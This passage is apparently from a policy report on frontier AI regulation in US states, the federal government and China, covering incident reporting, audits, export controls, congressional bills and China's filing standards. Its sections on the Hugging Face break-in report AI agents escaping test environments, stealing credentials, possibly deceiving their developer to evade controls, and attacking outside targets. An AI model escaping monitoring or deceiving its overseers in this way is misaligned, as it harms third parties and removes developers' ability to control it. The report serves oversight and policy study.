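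The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, which leaves only the fourth category. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so it falls outside the exclusion, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A lawyer could therefore argue that the break-in was reportable if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The state official who testified in August thought the incident fell short of the threshold.

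On 22 August, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). The company had opposed the law a year earlier.

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but in New York and Illinois it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The New York and Illinois rule makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

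The public will learn about incidents mainly from yearly summaries with the companies' names removed. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. The laws cover so few companies that a detailed summary might still identify the developer, and officials may therefore publish little more than a count of incidents.

### Protection for employees who report problems

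California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency. Neither law's special protection covers disclosures to journalists.

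Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update each person who files a report every month on the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

California makes such cases easier for employees to win. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

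The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repairs a crashed internal service and finds that AI agents caused the crash may not qualify. In California, that engineer would have to use the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* partly solves this by amending the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law.

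### Should outside audits be compulsory?

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in response to opposition. New York also dropped the idea. Illinois kept it and became the first state to require yearly third-party audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

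From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor with access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and its report covers whether the company has substantially complied, where it has not, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

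Audits would be useful in the other two states, where nobody outside the company routinely checks whether staff follow its public framework. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how much outsiders can contribute when they have access.

Audits give more people access to sensitive information, which is one argument against them. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and take no notes. The state receives only the redacted report, so the auditor may know more than the regulator.

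A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has no agreed test of whether a frontier developer's safeguards are good enough. The delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to develop one. Without one, developers could pay for reports that confirm little more than that the right documents exist.

Critics also worry about conflicting rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common model. The texts of the laws support the second view, since their definitions are nearly identical and the audit is the main addition. A company with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to afford the audit.

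The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that it measures a company largely against the company's own framework, so a developer that promises little could get an excellent report. The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, not its section on incident reporting. An auditor would check whether the company follows its own procedures for handling incidents, but would not have to look for incidents the company failed to report to the state.

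### Fines, subpoenas and California's suit against OpenAI

The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the same developer. Only the state attorney general can sue for these state penalties. There is no public record so far of a penalty under SB 53.

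California's biggest case against a frontier developer rests on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares. It does not cite SB 53, and neither of the laws it cites requires 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

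Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases containing health information.

Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to end these practices, the surrender of profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company more than the penalties.

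OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

The case also shows the limits of a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Bonta served one on OpenAI on 30 September. He complains that the company responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, then four months after the break-in, the state with the country's leading disclosure law was still struggling to find out what had happened.

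States without such a law can also use their general powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These powers help after something has gone wrong and become public, but they do not produce quarterly summaries from companies that have stayed out of the news.

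### Can a state compel a developer to speak?

The state laws face political opposition, including threats to withhold federal money from the states, though some bills in Congress would leave the laws in force. They may also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secrets argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but developers could still object that the law compels speech.

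Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome. A model's release date clearly qualifies, but a company's opinion on whether its model could help cause a catastrophe may not.

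Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California favour the developers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a duty to write reports on how online services might harm children, even though the public would not see the reports. A developer could argue that SB 53's quarterly summaries are similar, since they too contain a company's judgement of possible harm and go to the state in confidence.

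The states can reply that they are asking about a company's own product and conduct, not its views on other people's speech. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and the largest developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it. Companies in other industries must also disclose the hazards of their products.

If a court struck down one part of a law, the rest would probably survive, because all three laws allow the remaining parts to stand. Incident reports should be the easiest part to defend, since they record events that have already happened. Assessments of future catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge, and they are almost the only information the state receives about models that a company never releases.

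## The US federal government: voluntary testing, export orders and bills to license models

No federal law requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or report an incident, so the federal government formally requires less of them than California does. But the federal government can act more forcefully than the states. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two of Anthropic's models, a power that none of the three state laws grants. Otherwise, federal oversight has consisted of presidential orders, requests and pledges, and Congress has not voted on any of them.

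### The reporting order of 2023

The first federal disclosure duty for frontier developers came from an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could put military orders first and collect information from industry. Any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), or planned to, had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

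The reports covered the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully withholds required information risks up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

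*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, describes Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies as small compared with the controls that have followed. Critics at the time thought the rules went too far, because Congress had written the Act with military supplies in mind, not software. No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. He did not need Congress's consent, because Congress had never voted for the duty.

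### Testing by agreement

CAISI's access to models did not depend on the Defense Production Act, and it continued after the order ended. In August 2024 the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Three other developers now have agreements too. Developers benefit because government scientists with classified knowledge of weapons can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, which most company staff cannot do. But CAISI has no power to delay a release because of the results.

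In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose to give it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own systems. If the company had decided to sell the model to everyone, CAISI could have advised against the sale but could not have prevented it.

According to the Center for American Progress, the announcement of Mythos began the process that led to Trump's executive order on frontier models in June. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, gave Mythos's hacking ability as her reason for joining Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a bill. He had spent months trying to interest Democrats in it.

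### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

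Unlike a compute threshold, a relative definition like this does not go out of date. A model that counts as frontier this year will no longer count once better ones appear. But a developer cannot tell before training whether its next model will qualify, because that depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime.

The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This clause limits what officials may do under that section, but it does not affect the powers they already had under other laws.

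The administration reportedly completed the framework for the reviews in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the secrecy had also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by early September. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but it is harder to justify withholding which models the reviews cover or what happens when one does badly. Other governments also cannot adopt requirements they have not read, so an unpublished framework cannot serve as a common standard.

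### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. The model had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them.

Export control law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can apply them to a new item without asking Congress. Passing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. An online service can't easily sort its users by nationality, which would explain why an export measure cut off Americans too.

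The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. It strained the usual meaning of "export", because a person who uses a model online receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department had previously advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server was not, in itself, an export of the software. To control access to Fable, the department presumably had to treat a hosted model differently.

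Anthropic would have had trouble challenging the decision in court because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. The controls did not keep Anthropic off the market permanently, and on 9 November it released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the general public.

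OpenAI was next to release a major model. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked for this limited start and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned open access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Is this licensing without a law?

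The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. In its view, the administration now sets the standards that new models must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It also argues that OpenAI's consent to a limited launch was not entirely free, because the company agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

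A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. By that definition, Anthropic did face licensing in June, because exporting a controlled item without a licence is a crime. OpenAI, by contrast, complied with a request, and nobody has pointed to a law it would have broken by refusing. Two companies' experiences in one month do not establish that Google or Meta has had to wait for approval.

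Some supporters of strong regulation also use the word. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require approval before every release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does, and they mean this neutrally. They and the Center agree that a large American developer would now be unwise to release a much more capable model without first asking the White House.

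It is probably best described as a discretionary veto. For a developer, this is in some ways worse than a licence. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision by a set date and can appeal. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these assurances. The public also has less protection, because the government may block a dangerous model but is not obliged to look for one.

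The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of rules. Since February, the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether the export controls came from concern about hacking or from that dispute. The Center also imagines a president giving his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would not be able to tell if the framework were secret.

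### The accord of 29 September

The administration then turned to written pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

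The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. They cover internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and review by the board. The White House published them in a post on X, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

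| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

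The pledges are voluntary, and the accord does not penalize a company that misses a date. The last item is especially weak, since a company could "aim" to hold a meeting and never hold it. A public promise can still have some legal effect, because consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers. California's suit against OpenAI rests partly on the company's assurances about its own testing. But a court would need a specific promise to compare with the company's conduct, and "minimum internal standards" that each company writes for itself may not be specific enough.

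The auditors are the most promising part of the White House's list. Companies are due to hire them a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin, and it is easy to verify whether they have. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list also lacks Illinois's rules on auditors' independence and on publishing their findings, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a sympathetic consultant.

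The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that claims about the safety of AI systems still depend entirely on developers' own tests or on assessors chosen by them. The federation proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they do not risk losing a client if they find something unwelcome. Under the accord, the developer still chooses the auditor.

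### A standards authority run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to certify auditors through a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites The Information. The body would also set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. If it does not open until 2027, the six signatories of the accord will have to hire their auditors before it can certify any.

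The template is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. This works largely because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

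The developers' authority would have neither kind of support. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough backing inside the administration. Without a law, a developer could refuse to join, or could leave after an unfavourable finding, and keep selling its models. Large customers and insurers might insist on membership, which would give the authority some force. The organisers have not yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

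A private body could still be useful for writing technical standards. The developers' engineers know more than anyone else about how their agents escape from tests, and OpenAI itself says the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour. Three competitors could agree on a common form for incident reports within months, and a legislature could later make it compulsory. But the competitors are poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept, or to punish one another. Critics of self-regulation include Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive.

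### Who controls CAISI?

A government tester can come under political pressure, even though it does not depend on developers for fees. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *AP sources* (2026), with a headline that mentions concerns about the centre's independence.

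Some contact with the White House is normal for a centre whose findings may concern national security. An informal reporting line is more worrying because it leaves few records. If CAISI's testers conclude that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a disfavoured company's model is safe, their superiors could change or suppress the finding, possibly without Congress or the developer finding out.

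The centre also has no statute protecting it. One administration created it, and the next has renamed it twice. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan presented on 4 June, would have formally established CAISI and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Such a law would let Congress hold the centre's director to account for duties written in law, but the centre would not be fully independent, because the president would still appoint the commerce secretary.

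Part of the industry also wants a stronger CAISI. On 3 June a frontier developer published a blueprint that would make the centre the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the centre would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In exchange, the developer wanted Congress to turn existing state laws into federal law and then stop the states from going further.

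### How the bills in Congress became stricter

Proposals to license AI models predate Mythos. A 2023 framework from the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, proposed that developers of models such as GPT-4 register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, which would have made the Energy Department test the most powerful models before sale. Neither the framework nor the bill became law.

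The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan was milder. It would have required large frontier developers to write and follow risk management plans before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, which drew strong opposition.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive incident reports and registrations from developers. The under secretary would also license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess developers, and would have 180 days to write the main rules, including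 minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

Its list of reportable incidents resembles the states' but appears to be broader. The summary includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control, while California, New York and Illinois require reports of these only if someone dies or is injured. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, whether or not the agents had deceived their developer. The July bill also based coverage on a company's spending on AI research and development instead of its revenue, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no product, which the state laws largely exempt.

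A narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, dates from 25 June. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary within seven days of discovering them. The department would pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, and would decide which models the law covers after consulting developers, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports.

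In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July, so the bill would have set a reporting deadline of 27 July. If the department had considered the incident serious enough, committee chairs would have known about it by 29 July. But on 31 July, a House subcommittee was still relying on blog posts and news reports. The bill also covers capabilities, so a developer would have to report a model like Mythos even if nothing had gone wrong.

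By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have created a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

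### The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Three proposals now before Congress are more ambitious. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer has Obernolte's name on it, though she says they are still talking.

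All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
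| Condition for release | The model meets federal safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The evaluators inside the company would matter more, because they could see test results as they arrived instead of relying on the developer's report. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer seeking approval has a strong reason to hand over whatever the regulator asks for. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on reports and registrations, and its sponsors emphasised transparency.

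Government evaluators do not need to please the companies they assess, but few people have the right skills, and developers pay them far more than the government does. A private verification organisation can offer better salaries and grow faster, but it has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays for the assessment. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have both licensed and overseen these organisations. That oversight would help if the office had staff who could recognise a poor assessment.

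**Internal models.** The SAFE AI Act covers testing before a company deploys a model internally or sells it. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a company could apparently use a model for its own research without a licence. This is a serious gap if developers keep their most capable models for internal use. The MONITOR Act would apparently also not cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

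Even the SAFE AI Act might not have prevented that incident, because the agents escaped during a test, and more testing creates more opportunities to escape. But government evaluators in the same building might have understood the warning signs sooner than OpenAI's staff did. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If the final wording imposed strict liability, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving carelessness.

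The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the speed of AI progress directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capability, which has no agreed unit. However, a limit on computing power would not stop a company from finding more efficient training methods, and AI systems that do research might be good at finding them.

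The commerce secretary's power under the SAFE AI Act to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a shorter deadline of 180 days, but that was for writing rules, and companies would then have needed time to comply.

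None of the three bills can pass quickly. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the majority. The president could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. So far, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

The agreement to leave stronger state laws in force may prove the most lasting change. In June, the proposed federal law would have suspended the states' powers for three years, and in July its sponsors were still offering companies a single national standard. All three December texts preserve stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants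 Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

### Voluntary schemes or compulsion?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary schemes. The administration finished a testing framework about four months after the announcement of Mythos. In roughly the same period, Congress produced a draft and a bill. An agreement is also easier to correct. If CAISI and a developer find that a test no longer reveals anything, they can replace it the next day, while a regulator may need months of public consultation to change a rule.

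Developers may also be more candid when what they disclose cannot lead to a fine. A company that expects punishment for every bad test result has a reason to run fewer tests or to let its lawyers write the reports. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the September accord a positive step in many ways because it points towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

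These advantages last only if developers keep cooperating when it is against their interests, and four leading companies have already weakened or dropped promises to pause development. A company that voluntarily delays a profitable model also risks losing customers to one that does not, and Microsoft and Amazon have not made the promises in the accord. Announcing her bill, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." A law would apply to every developer within its scope and protect the cautious ones from being undercut.

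A licensing law would give any president a permanent way to reward friends and punish critics. But that objection applies even more to the present arrangement, in which the government has already used an export law to remove two models from the market. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive discloses the decision, the developer can challenge it in court and, perhaps, Congress can overrule it. Such a law would bind the government as well as the companies, which no voluntary scheme can do.

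The Institute for Law & AI wants legislation "as soon as possible". If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its current form in early 2027, most of its measures would take effect in the second half of 2028. Until then, the government would rely mainly on what developers agreed to tell it about new models, and its most reliable way to stop a model would be an emergency order.

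## China: filing before release and national test standards

The MONITOR Act would require American developers to get government approval before releasing a model. China has required something similar for public chatbots since August 2023, although it calls the procedure a filing. Officials test a service before its launch, mainly to check the content of the model's output.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They have no threshold for training compute or revenue, so a start-up's chatbot falls under the same rules as a frontier model. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

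### How a chatbot gets to market

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This phrase is vague enough to cover a chatbot that anyone can use. The filing goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and polices online content.

The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company offering a generative AI service must file its algorithm with the national CAC and the service itself with the provincial office. The algorithm filing consists mostly of forms, a self-assessment and a description for publication.

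The second filing is more demanding. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou from 广州市工业和信息化局, sets out six steps. The company notifies the provincial office and gets a form, prepares its documents, assesses its own model, and submits everything along with test accounts. The provincial office then reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company must change it or correct the documents and apply again. If it passes, the national CAC reviews it again and issues a filing number.

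The file includes:

- a description of the model, its training data and how the company moderates content;
- the security assessment report;
- the user agreement and privacy policy;
- the rules for the people who label training data;
- the list of blocked keywords and the test questions;
- one test account with the company's added filters and one without them.

The last item is the most useful to an inspector, who can enter the same question in both accounts and see whether a safe answer comes from the model or only from a filter around it. The American state laws don't give officials this kind of access.

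An app that only calls an already filed model goes through a simpler procedure with the local office, called registration, and does not have to submit an assessment report. Both kinds of service must show users the model's name and number.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Among foreign companies, Apple extended the filing for Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in 第一财经's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). The city of Beijing says it has cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

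### What happens to a company that skips the filing

The Interim Measures rely on other laws for penalties and set no fines of their own. If those laws don't specify a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The separate rules on algorithm filing allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

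Losing market access costs far more than that. In July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told their makers that they lacked the necessary permits (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law.

A draft regulation from July 2026 would add a blacklist for companies that seriously break the rules for internet services. These companies could face restrictions or a ban from the industry, which is meant to stop them from reopening under another name, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The public consultation closed on 2 August.

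### A standard written in numbers

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains pass marks, unlike ETSI's baseline. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

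The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended and formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it risks failing the state's review.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. It has to repeat the check after collection and then filter everything that remains.

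The company also builds three sets of test material:

- at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly;
- at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a harmful answer, updated monthly;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, also updated monthly.

Suppose a company has trained a text-only chatbot on 50 million documents. The results in this example are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the standard.

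| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 documents | 96% clean | 3,872 clean (96.8%) | Pass |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10%, here 5 million documents | 98% clean | 4.93 million clean (98.6%) | Pass |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 934 clean (93.4%) | Pass |
| Answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 917 clean (91.7%) | Pass |
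| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%) | Fail |

The chatbot fails the section on model output because it must pass every check, and it refused 18 harmless questions when the limit is 15. If the company loosens the filters, the model may start answering questions that it should refuse, and it can answer only three more of those and still pass that check. The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

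The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% threshold for answers are requirements in the main text. The other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods, so assessors have more room to depart from them.

Numerical requirements are easy to check, but these have two weaknesses. The company writes its own questions and can make them easy, although the provincial office also runs tests. The sample of 300 is also small, so a model that would refuse only 93% of all the questions it should refuse still has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in the sample.

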